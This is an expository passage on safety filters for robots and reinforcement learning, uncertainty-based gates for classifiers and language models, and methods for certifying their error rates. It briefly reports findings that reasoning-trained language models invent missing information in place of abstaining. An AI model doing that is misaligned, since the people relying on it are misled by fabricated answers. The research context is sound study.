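A common remedy is to let the program violate constraints but penalize the violations. Schoellig and colleagues note that in a convex problem, a large enough penalty proportional to the violation doesn't change the solution as long as all the constraints can be satisfied together. When they can't, the system loses its guarantee for at least one of them. The penalty weights, which an engineer has to choose beforehand, then determine whether the robot risks a collision with the wall or with the vehicle behind it.

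### Getting stuck without breaking a rule

A filter can meet every constraint and still prevent the machine from doing its job. Suppose a robot's controller steers it straight towards a target at the origin by proposing velocity −x at position x. An elliptical obstacle centred at (−2, 0) lies across its path, extending 1 m from its centre along the direction of travel and 4 m to each side. When the robot reaches the front of the obstacle at (−3, 0), the controller proposes a velocity of (3, 0). This velocity points directly into the obstacle, so the filter reduces it to zero and the robot stops there permanently.

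Moving the robot slightly sideways doesn't free it. The proposed velocity steers it back towards the middle more strongly than the obstacle's curve steers it outwards, so it slides back to (−3, 0). If the obstacle were a circle with a radius of 1 m, the curve would have the stronger effect, and the slightest push would send the robot around it.

The robot gets stuck at an unwanted equilibrium, a resting point that the filter has added. A filter can also send a system round the same loop forever (a limit cycle) or let it drift away without limit. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows that unwanted equilibria that attract the system can arise with many controllers and filter settings, even if the safe set is convex, so removing obstacles is not enough to rule them out.

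Tuning can often help. In the example, suppose the filter's distance measure gives the square of a sideways correction a tenth of the weight it gives the square of a forward correction. The filter then adds more sideways motion each time it removes forward motion, and (−3, 0) no longer attracts the robot. Chen and colleagues automate this kind of adjustment for linear systems. Their program simulates many paths and adjusts the controller, the weights of the distance measure and the rate α together to bring the paths closer to the target. It accepts only controllers that would reach the target without the filter. In their obstacle-avoidance simulations, this removed resting points that had attracted the system, while keeping the safety guarantee.

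Tuning can't remove every unwanted resting point. If the safe region has a hole in it, as it does around an obstacle, Chen and colleagues say the best possible result is a single unwanted resting point that does not attract the system. A robot with slightly noisy sensors would soon leave it. Their method also doesn't prove that tuning will succeed. It lowers the average loss over simulated paths, so the system could still get stuck from a rare starting position.

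Choi and colleagues studied a less visible failure, in which a barrier function enforces its own constraint while another part of the state grows without bound. For example, if a cart balancing a pole must not hit a wall, a filter that constrains only the cart's position may brake so hard that the pole falls over. They give conditions under which the rest of the state stays bounded. Roughly, it must be possible to stabilize the rest of the system using only pushes in the direction that the barrier condition allows, and in some cases the rates in that condition must also be high enough. They advise checking these conditions before using a barrier function, and stabilizing the rest of the system while enforcing the constraint.

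### Learning with the filter in place

Training a policy by trial and error involves many bad actions, so a real machine needs the filter during training too. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance, although researchers have often assumed that it does. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action would take the system out of the largest control invariant safe set. The best policy for the filtered system, run with the same filter, then earns as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

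A perfect filter leaves every safe action available and turns every other action into a safe one, so a policy behind it can do exactly what a safe policy without a filter can do. This does not hold for a cautious filter, which also changes some safe actions. If the filter makes the car slow down 20 m from the wall when 10 m would be enough, training cannot recover the lost time.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal between pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One filter used a neural network to judge whether a state was safe, and had some violations, but fewer than two common training methods without a filter. The other simulated a backup policy to check that the car could still come to a stop, and had no violations in any of five training runs per task. With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as with the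 unfiltered methods. The second filter also made learning faster on the circling task, probably because the car spent less time on moves that would end at the wall. Avoiding violations this way depends on predicting the car's motion correctly, which is easier in a simulator than on a road.

The theorem covers only the end of training, not how long training takes. As in constraint layers, projection can slow learning because it hides differences between unsafe proposals. For the robot 2 m from the wall, proposals of 3 and 5 m/s both become 2 m/s and earn the same reward, which gives the policy no signal that 3 m/s was closer to a safe speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

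One study compared two methods of training with a projection filter. The first treats the filter as part of the outside world, so the policy learns about it only through the rewards. The second treats it as the last layer of the policy and computes gradients through it. For policies that always return the same action in the same state, the second method often failed to converge on the harder of four simulated tasks, while the first did not. For the policies with random variation that the study tested, both methods gave the same results.

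A penalty that grows with the size of the correction restores the missing training signal by making 5 m/s score worse than 3 m/s, and 3 m/s worse than 2 m/s. With suitable penalties, training through the filter matched or beat the other approach on all four tasks, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Krasowski and colleagues also got their best results with a penalty, and even a constant penalty for each intervention helped.

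A drawback of the penalty is that it changes the policy's training objective. When Markgraf and colleagues set it too high, performance on the pendulum task fell sharply. In a navigation task where the best path runs close to obstacles, penalties slightly lowered the reward of policies whose actions varied randomly. The theorem suggests that a designer who has time for long training may not need a penalty, provided the filter is close to perfect.

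Without a penalty, however, nothing in training discourages the policy from proposing unsafe actions, because the filter always corrects them. In use, it may propose moving towards the wall at 5 m/s at every step, leaving the filter to reduce the speed. Such a policy is safe only with its filter, so it can't serve as the backup if the filter's solver fails.

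## Measuring uncertainty for a gate

A safety filter with an accurate model of the machine can calculate whether an action is safe, but a gate has no equivalent way to check a diagnosis. It depends on how well its uncertainty score ranks wrong outputs above right ones.

### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a classifier labels ten tumours as benign or malignant, and later tests show that seven labels were right. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the label it chose. The table lists the cases from lowest to highest score. Each row also gives the coverage and selective risk of a gate that releases that case and all those above it.

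| Score | Label | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.02 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.04 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.05 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.10 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.15 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.20 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.40 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A perfect score would put the three errors last, so the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage and then rise to 12.5%, 22% and 30%. The average of the risk column, which summarizes the curve, is 15.3% here and would be 6.5% with the perfect order. Another common summary is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct output. In the table, 16 of the 21 such pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.76. A random score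 would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1.

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 makes this gate stricter but raises the risk from 14% to 25%. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that accuracy never falls as a gate gets stricter if and only if no band of cases is more accurate than the cases with lower uncertainty taken together. The looser gate's accuracy is a weighted average of the stricter gate's accuracy and that of the band between them, so the looser gate is more accurate whenever the band is more accurate than the stricter gate. In the table, the labels scoring from 0.10 to 0.20 are all correct, while only three of the four with lower scores are. With ten cases, this could easily be chance. Doku recommends looking for such bands in a large set of labelled cases before deployment.

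### When order is enough

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A gate doesn't need calibration, because it releases the same cases if a programmer halves both the threshold and every score in the table. Calibration also isn't enough, since a classifier that reported 70% confidence for all ten tumours would be perfectly calibrated on them, but a gate could not use its scores to tell right labels from wrong ones.

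In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested this on photographs in 100 classes. They recalibrated three networks by temperature scaling, which divides a network's class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Calibration improved, but the gap between the accuracy at each coverage and the best possible accuracy hardly changed. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder some cases, but the effect is small. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap more than any other method they tried. Some calibration methods can harm a gate. For example, sorting the scores into a few bins gives all the cases in a bin the same score, so the gate can no longer rank them.

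Calibration matters when the uncertainty value is used as a probability. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of a doctor's time, and a referral takes five minutes, the gate should release a label when its probability of error is below 5%. This works only if labels given a 5% probability of error are wrong about 5% of the time. Calibration also matters when a doctor reads the value or when one threshold applies to two models. If engineers instead choose the threshold from the errors they observe on labelled cases, the values only need to rank cases by how likely the model is to be wrong.

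### Scores from a classifier

Top-class probability, the basis of the score in the table, takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already produces it. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested it on small photographs in ten classes, using a network that labelled 92.9% of 10,000 test images correctly. The AUROC was 0.923, and the 5,000 images with the lowest uncertainty contained 8 of the 708 errors. The entropy of all ten probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, ranked the images almost identically.

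The test images were similar to the training images. Far from the training data, top-class probability can fail completely, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference*. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces, and the outermost pieces extend forever, so the difference between two class scores can keep growing with distance. If the scores of two classes differ by 2 at some point, the top class has a probability of 88%. Five times as far out in the same direction, the difference may be 10 and the probability 99.995%, even with no training example nearby.

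Ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differ. The networks are usually trained on the same data from different random starting points. Five networks take five times as much computation as one, both to train and to use. Rabanser avoids the extra training by comparing versions of a single network saved at different stages.

Disagreement also helps separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Suppose two networks each give a tumour a 50% chance of being malignant. They agree that the scan doesn't settle the question. If one says 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but at least one of them has learned something wrong, which more data might correct. With the entropy H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p, the epistemic part is

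H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

The first term is 1 bit for both pairs. The second term, which estimates the noise, is 1 bit when both networks are undecided and 0.08 bits when they contradict each other. The epistemic part is the difference, which is 0 bits for the undecided pair and 0.92 bits for the contradictory pair. A gate that used only the epistemic part would release the undecided pair's label, which is wrong half the time. The total is a better guide to whether to release an output. The split is more useful afterwards, for deciding whether to use a different medical test (if the uncertainty is mostly noise) or collect more training examples (if it is mostly epistemic).

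Distance from the training data is meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. A program can measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of known examples. This adds little computation if the program stores only an average for each class, but more if it must search all the examples. Distance misses ambiguity, because a blurred image of a common animal can be close to many training examples and still be impossible to label. In Gogulapati's test, the distance to the average example of the predicted class had an AUROC of only 0.822. But the test contained no unfamiliar kinds of image, where distance should help most, and more refined distance measures might do better.

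### Agreement between sampled answers

Users of a commercial language model often can't see its probabilities. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), for example, had no access to those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users can still ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how many answers agree. This takes ten times the computation, and a literal comparison would count "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as different answers.

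Semantic entropy solves the wording problem. A second model checks which answers imply each other, a program groups those together, and the score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten answers to a question about Australia's capital mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. If all ten mean the same city, it is zero, however they are worded and whether or not the city is correct.

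Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied such repeated errors in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on one set of general-knowledge questions and two sets of medical and biological questions. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a simple statistical model that uses the language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. The probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong. On the general-knowledge questions, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC for Llama (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral (0.82 against 0.75). The probe did better for Qwen (0.89 against 0.84), and the two tied for Gemma.

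With Qwen, many answers had a semantic entropy near zero, including both right and wrong ones. No threshold can separate answers with the same score. If 30% of answers score exactly zero and a fifth of those are wrong, even the strictest gate that releases anything has a selective risk of 20%. Ministral had a similar problem on the biomedical questions, where a gate using entropy scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the minimum error rate the gate could reach. The combination also improved most other results, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions. Larger models may behave differently.

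### Language models as their own gates

A language model can also act as its own gate by abstaining when it can't answer a question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this with *AbstentionBench*, which contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have false premises or no known answer, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. Across 20 models, size made almost no difference to how often they abstained when they should. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. These two models often invented the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. Another language model judged the responses and matched human labels in 88% of a sample, so small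 differences in the results are not reliable.

Newer models have similar problems. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average. The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was available, from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Abstention rose most for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by about 11 points each, and only these two increases were statistically significant. A model's abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of whether it can tell which questions to leave unanswered.

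More reasoning does not seem to fix this. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. Abstention rates ranged from 9% to 39% across models, and most abstentions occurred when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, not when the instruction was ambiguous.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often leave this out of their responses. This is a reason to use a probe as well as the model's written response. Training may also help. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) teaches a model to write a fixed "I don't know", which a program can detect without a second model to judge the response.

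### Missing data and changed conditions

An uncertainty score that works for one cause of error can be useless for another. Doku demonstrated this with a program that predicts film ratings, which measured confidence by the amount of training data behind each prediction. For new users, this was the number of ratings the film already had. Withholding the least certain 25% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 points, and the error fell at each step as the share withheld rose to that level.

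Doku then trained the program on early ratings and tested it on later ones. Withholding 10% of predictions lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than with no gate. The amount of data does not show whether tastes have since changed. Disagreement among five models was more useful here, lowering the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point. Rabanser and Papernot also found that selective classifiers fell further short of the best possible curve as conditions became less like those in training. One of their tests used tissue images from a different hospital system.

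When a model is weak, a gate has to withhold many of its outputs to reach high accuracy, even if the uncertainty score ranks cases well. In another of Doku's tests, a program assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways and got 35% right. Accuracy rose steadily as the gate became stricter, reaching 64% at 23% coverage and 93% at 3% coverage. A hospital that required 93% accuracy would have to review 97 of every 100 cases by hand. Even with a perfect uncertainty score, the gate could release at most 35% of cases without error.

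### Combining several scores

Combining scores should help if they catch different errors. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPROUT, a monitor that draws on nine kinds of uncertainty measure, including top-class probability, entropy, agreement with nearby examples and agreement with other classifiers. A separate classifier uses these measures to decide whether to reject the monitored classifier's output. For tabular data, the researchers trained this separate classifier on 26 datasets and tested it on five others.

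On one set of network traffic, a simple classifier mislabelled 22.6% of cases. SPROUT rejected the same share and released no wrong labels. For one network that labelled photographs of food, the wrong labels released fell from 16.7% to 3.3% of all inputs. The reduction was small for photographs of flowers and facial expressions. Classification took four to five times as long with the monitor.

In SPROUT's monitor for labelled tables, agreement with other classifiers accounted for 87% of the measures' total importance. Some of these classifiers are among the strongest for such data, so part of SPROUT's success may come from a strong classifier checking a weak one. In that case, it would be simpler to use the strong classifier's answer.

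Adding a score can also make the combination worse. When Gogulapati added distance to a combination of top-class probability and entropy, the AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881 and the errors among the 5,000 most trusted images rose from 8 to 34, although calibration improved slightly. This may be because the method for combining the scores fits probabilities, not order, so noise in the distance reshuffled images that the other two scores had ranked well. Gogulapati did not test this explanation, and the result comes from a single training run.

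### Confidently wrong

All these scores come from the same model or the same data as the output, so they may miss errors that the model makes with confidence. Rocha and colleagues argue that adding an uncertainty estimate to a trained network can't fix this in general. Whether the training data determine the answer to a new question depends on the rule that generated the data, and scores based on disagreement or distance don't contain that rule.

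Their example uses the function sin(x² + y²). They trained six networks on 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, then tested them at distances of up to 4. The true values always lie between −1 and 1, but the networks' average error was over 4. The networks disagreed by only about a quarter of that error. They all continue the curve in straight lines, so they make similar mistakes. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that they are right.

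Because the sine function repeats, someone who knew the rule could have answered 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data. Those questions were on average farther from the data than the rest, and the networks disagreed more about them, so both measures of uncertainty were higher where they should have been lower.

I'd expect this reversal to matter less for a gate than Rocha and colleagues suggest.

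The networks were badly wrong on both kinds of question, so withholding every distant output would have been correct. The low disagreement is the more serious problem because it could cause a gate to release these errors. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens on ordinary data.

A gate can let fewer errors through by combining signals that fail for different reasons. If a gate misses 10% of errors and an independent check misses 10% of those, 1% get through, but if both miss the same errors, 10% still do. Two networks trained on the same scans are likely to miss the same errors, whereas a laboratory test misses different ones.

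Another approach is to record what happens after each output and learn from the mistakes. The correctness probe does this with marked answers. But outcomes may arrive late, and the pattern of errors can change. Doku trained a classifier to predict which film ratings the program would get badly wrong. The classifier's AUROC was about 0.71 on the training data but only 0.61 to 0.62 on later ratings, new users and new films.

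Knowing a problem's structure helps more, when such knowledge is available. Rocha and colleagues also ran a program that searched for a formula instead of fitting a network. It recovered sin(x² + y²) and answered the 56.3% of questions almost exactly. When they removed the sine from the operations it could use, the best remaining formula fitted the training data noticeably badly, which revealed the failure before they tested the program on any distant question. Few real problems have such a short formula, and tumour diagnosis certainly doesn't. But even knowing only that the values must lie between −1 and 1 would have been enough to spot many of the networks' errors. The distance that projection moves an output gives the same kind of warning, and it doesn't depend on the network's confidence.

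### Inputs designed to mislead

Deliberate manipulation is harder to handle than ordinary error. Someone who can alter an input may find a change that makes the output wrong while keeping the uncertainty score low, or one that raises the score of a correct output so that the gate withholds it. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can also train it to appear uncertain about chosen cases while it remains accurate, which gives the owner an excuse to deny service. An audit of calibration can detect this, because the model's stated confidence in those cases is lower than its accuracy.

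It might seem easier to detect a manipulated input than to classify it correctly. The computer scientist Florian Tramèr proved that, if computing time is no object, the two problems are nearly equivalent. Suppose a gated classifier labels an original input x correctly. For every altered version within a distance ε of x, it either gives the same correct label or abstains. From this one can build a classifier that never abstains and resists changes of up to ε/2:

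1. Take the altered input, which is at most ε/2 from x.
2. Search all inputs within ε/2 of it for one that the gate releases.
3. Return the label of that input.

The search covers only inputs within ε of x, so any label the gate releases there is correct. The search always succeeds because x is one of those inputs and the gate releases its label.

The search could take impractically long, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast detector where no fast robust classifier exists. But if a detector catches nearly all manipulated inputs, a robust classifier must exist for changes half as large. Researchers have found such classifiers very hard to build, so a claim of near-perfect detection needs strong evidence, including tests by attackers who know how the gate works.

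## Setting the threshold and what error rate it guarantees

An uncertainty score ranks cases, but someone still has to choose the threshold above which the gate withholds outputs. They can base this threshold on how much harm errors and abstentions would cause, or on the errors observed in labelled cases.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule sets the threshold by assigning a penalty of 1 to an error, c to an abstention and 0 to a correct output. An output that is right with probability p has an expected penalty of 1 − p if the gate releases it and c if the gate withholds it, so the gate should release it when p ≥ 1 − c. The earlier example, in which the gate released a diagnosis if its probability of error was below 5%, is this rule with c = 0.05.

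*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two labels. With c = 0.2, the gate returns "malignant" if the probability of malignancy is above 0.8 and "benign" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. It returns "malignant" at both 0.88 and 0.96, so the estimates need to be accurate only near the cut-offs. If c is 0.5 or more, abstaining is never better than predicting, because the more likely of the two labels has a probability of at least 0.5.

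The rule is optimal only if p is the true probability. In practice nobody knows that probability exactly, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out, and it is especially difficult to estimate with deep networks, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Suppose the labels a network gives with 95% confidence are right only 85% of the time. If c = 0.05, the gate releases these labels at an average cost of 0.15, three times the cost of withholding them.

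Many hospitals would also struggle to quantify the harm of a wrong diagnosis. They can more easily state a risk budget α, the highest selective risk they will accept, and choose the threshold from the model's errors on labelled cases.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Choosing the loosest threshold at which the error rate among released calibration cases is at most α often lets the true selective risk exceed α. If the true risk at some threshold is exactly α, the observed rate will be at or below α in roughly half of all samples by chance. Searching many thresholds for the loosest one that passes makes this failure more likely, because the search tends to pick thresholds at which the sample happened to contain few errors.

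*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured how often this happens, using simulated scores and 200 calibration cases. Thresholds chosen this way exceeded a 5% budget in 49% of trials when 10% of the model's outputs were wrong, and in 70–73% of trials when 30% or 50% were wrong. Adding a small allowance does not fix the method in general. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which the rule adds one imaginary error to the count and still exceeds its target, even though all the cases are independent draws from the same distribution.

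A certified threshold replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. Zhou and Wang describe the procedure as follows:

1. Fix the model and the score, and collect n labelled cases that played no part in building either.
2. Sort the cases by uncertainty score. Each score is a candidate threshold, and a gate with that threshold would release the prefix of the list that ends there.
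3. For each prefix, count the errors and compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound may be too low with probability at most δ/n.
4. Keep the largest threshold whose bound is at most α. If none passes, withhold everything.

Dividing δ by n corrects for the search. Each of the n bounds fails with probability at most δ/n, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. If none fails, every threshold that passes is within the budget, including the one the procedure keeps.

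Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, searches without dividing δ. The procedure fixes a list of thresholds in advance, tests them from the strictest to the loosest at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that breaks the budget only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. But if the strictest threshold releases too few calibration cases to pass, the search ends before it reaches the others.

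### How many cases a certificate needs

For a fixed threshold and a given number of released cases, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution. *SIFT* (2026) uses this distribution to certify thresholds with calibration samples of any size, whereas a normal approximation is reliable only for large samples. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is the highest error rate at which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least δ/n.

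If a prefix of k cases contains no errors, the bound u solves (1 − u)ᵏ = δ/n. It is therefore at most α when

k ≥ ln(n/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α)).

With 200 calibration cases, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the numerator is 7.60 and the denominator is 0.105, so a prefix with no errors needs at least 73 cases. A prefix with one error needs at least 96.

A simpler bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(n/δ)/(2k)) to the observed error rate. An error-free prefix needs about ln(n/δ)/(2α²) cases, which is 380 here. With only 200 cases, Hoeffding's bound can't certify any threshold, even for a model that makes no mistakes. The bound is wide because it allows for the largest variance a quantity between 0 and 1 can have, while rare errors have much smaller variance. For a budget of 5%, the earlier bound needs 149 error-free cases and Hoeffding's needs about 1,520.

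In Zhou and Wang's simulation with 10% wrong outputs and a 10% budget, the exact bound certified thresholds that released 54.5% of cases on average, while Hoeffding's bound released none. Across 2,700 such runs with various certified rules and settings, none exceeded its budget, although δ allowed up to 10% to do so. The correction for the search is therefore quite cautious and gives up some coverage unnecessarily.

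### The exact guarantee

If calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable, the selective risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration cases. The binomial calculation uses the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from one distribution. If a hundred hospitals each calibrated a gate on their own patients with δ = 0.1, up to about ten would be expected to get a gate whose selective risk exceeds α, and they could not tell from the calibration data which gates those were.

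The error budget α applies to the average error rate across released outputs. An output that only just passes the threshold may have a much higher chance of being wrong than α, because more confident outputs bring the average down.

Conformal risk control, a related family of methods, also averages over the calibration draw. If half of all calibration samples led to gates with a 2% error rate and half to gates with 18%, the average would be 10%. A hospital that calibrates only once might prefer the stronger guarantee. The original form of conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but selective risk can rise, as it did in the table of ten tumours.

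Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows what this costs. The average selective risk may exceed α by up to

2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the sorted list when one case is removed from the data. With 500 calibration cases, α = 0.1 and an average K of 5, the excess is at most 1.8 percentage points. Angelopoulos estimates K by resampling the data, but Wang and colleagues note that this estimate has no general guarantee for finite samples. Their own method starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and loosens it by a limited number of places.

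A certificate of this kind also doesn't guarantee a minimum coverage. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gate can satisfy it by withholding nearly everything, which is useless to an operator who needs to automate half the work. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) certifies a minimum coverage together with the maximum risk, and its program reports failure if it can't establish both. The method needs separate data for training the model, choosing the candidate thresholds and certifying them.

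### The abstention floor

No method of choosing thresholds can make an inaccurate model meet a strict budget without withholding many of its outputs. Let μ be the model's error rate without a gate and q the coverage. The errors divide into those among released outputs, whose rate may be at most α, and those among withheld outputs, whose rate can't exceed 1. Therefore

μ ≤ αq + (1 − q).

Solving for the withheld share gives

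1 − q ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Kotte applies this abstention floor to language models that extract names from news articles. The largest model tested, with 72 billion parameters, had an error rate of 24%. To reduce that to 10%, a gate must withhold at least 0.14/0.9, or 15.6%, of the model's outputs. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 42%, the floor is 35.6%. On a set of open-ended factual questions, the average error rate was 80%, so the floor is 78%.

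A gate reaches the floor only if every output it withholds is completely wrong, so real gates usually withhold much more. For Doku's hospital program, the floor for a 7% error rate is 62%, but the gate had to withhold 97% of cases. If the worst output counts as only a fraction M of an error, the floor rises to (μ − α)/(M − α), because withholding an output then removes less error.

The floor explains much of what Kotte found across 716 configurations, which combined six open models, eight datasets, up to six uncertainty scores and target error rates of up to 20%. Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, and a tighter method certified 80. The tighter method treats calibration as a series of bets that the error rate is below α, and certifies a threshold if the winnings grow large enough. No certified gate exceeded its target error rate on test data from the same source. Most of the certifiable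 cases came from tasks with low error rates before gating, such as extracting fields into JSON, where the average was 3%. On the harder tasks, only 13–28% of the combinations of model, dataset and score could be certified, even with a 40% target.

An engineer can estimate μ from a modest labelled sample before calibrating. If the floor is already higher than the share of cases that people can review, a better threshold won't help, and the engineer needs either a better model or a looser target.

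### Deployment on cases of a new kind

All of these certificates depend on exchangeability, and deployment often breaks it. Zhou and Wang simulated six groups of cases that differed in how often the model was wrong and how well the score separated right from wrong. When they mixed all six groups in both calibration and testing, certified thresholds exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials, within the 10% that the certificate allows. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the same methods exceeded the budget in 9–30% of trials, depending on the bound and the budget.

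Whether a gate failed depended on which groups were missing from calibration. One test used a detector of AI-generated images, calibrated on pictures from four image generators and tested on pictures from three others, with a budget of 20%. The gate never exceeded its budget when the test included at most one of the three generators whose pictures were hardest to detect. It exceeded the budget in 21% of trials with two of them and in every trial with all three. In a test on machine sounds, the gate exceeded its budget in 63% of the trials where valves were among the machines missing from calibration, and in none of the others.

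Zhou and Wang tried a stricter rule, which computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the lowest. In the simulation, this cut the exact bound's failure rate to between 0 and 7%, but with a 10% budget, coverage fell from 62% to 2%. The rule also has no guarantee for groups that were not included in calibration.

Reweighting can help if only the mix of inputs changes and the chance of an error on any particular kind of input stays the same. If difficult scans are twice as common in the new hospital, each difficult calibration case counts double. Liu and colleagues tested certificates for both risk and minimum coverage in 1,024 simulated settings. Their method certified 583 with the correct weights and 8 when the weights were estimated from data. No certified gate broke either requirement. When they tested a real change of source, from one set of reading-comprehension questions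 to another based on news articles, the method certified no threshold. Liu and colleagues also prove that knowing only an upper limit on the weights is not enough in general, however large the samples are.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The set is meant to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The literature calls this probability coverage, but we call it the hit rate here to avoid confusion with the share of outputs that a gate releases.

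Gibbs and Candès explain split conformal prediction, the common version, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand, and an engineer has 99 past forecasts that were not used in training. The engineer sorts their errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 4 megawatts. The prediction set for the next hour is then the forecast plus or minus 4 megawatts.

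If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties), so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds for any model, because a poor one gets wider sets. It also holds at every step if the engineer keeps adding new cases to the calibration data. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows this for full conformal prediction, a version that doesn't set aside separate calibration data.

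The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, and a particular sample may give somewhat more or less. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, give a bound on the average gap for independent cases with continuous scores. At step t it is

1/(2√(t + 1)) + 1/t,

which is 6 percentage points at step 100 and about half a point at step 10,000.

For a classifier, the set contains every label whose score passes the threshold, and a gate can release an output when only one label is left. But the hit rate is measured over all inputs, not just those with released outputs. If half the sets contain a single label and all the misses fall in that half, a hit rate of 90% gives a selective risk, the error rate among released labels, of 20%. A hospital that wants to limit these errors should therefore certify the selective risk directly.

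### Adjusting the threshold as conditions change

When conditions drift, old cases become a poor guide to new ones. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, corrects the threshold after every outcome. It builds each set as if the permitted miss rate were αₜ, then updates this working value:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next set. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the working value settles only if one set in ten misses.

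The proof needs no assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns a set with every possible value in it, which can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. The working value therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps then shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

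If α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. A larger γ tightens the bound in fewer steps but makes the set sizes fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate each day. With a fixed α, the hit rate over periods of about two years strayed far from 90% for some shares, including those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, it differed from 90% by no more than would be expected by chance.

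### Why a good average doesn't protect a single decision

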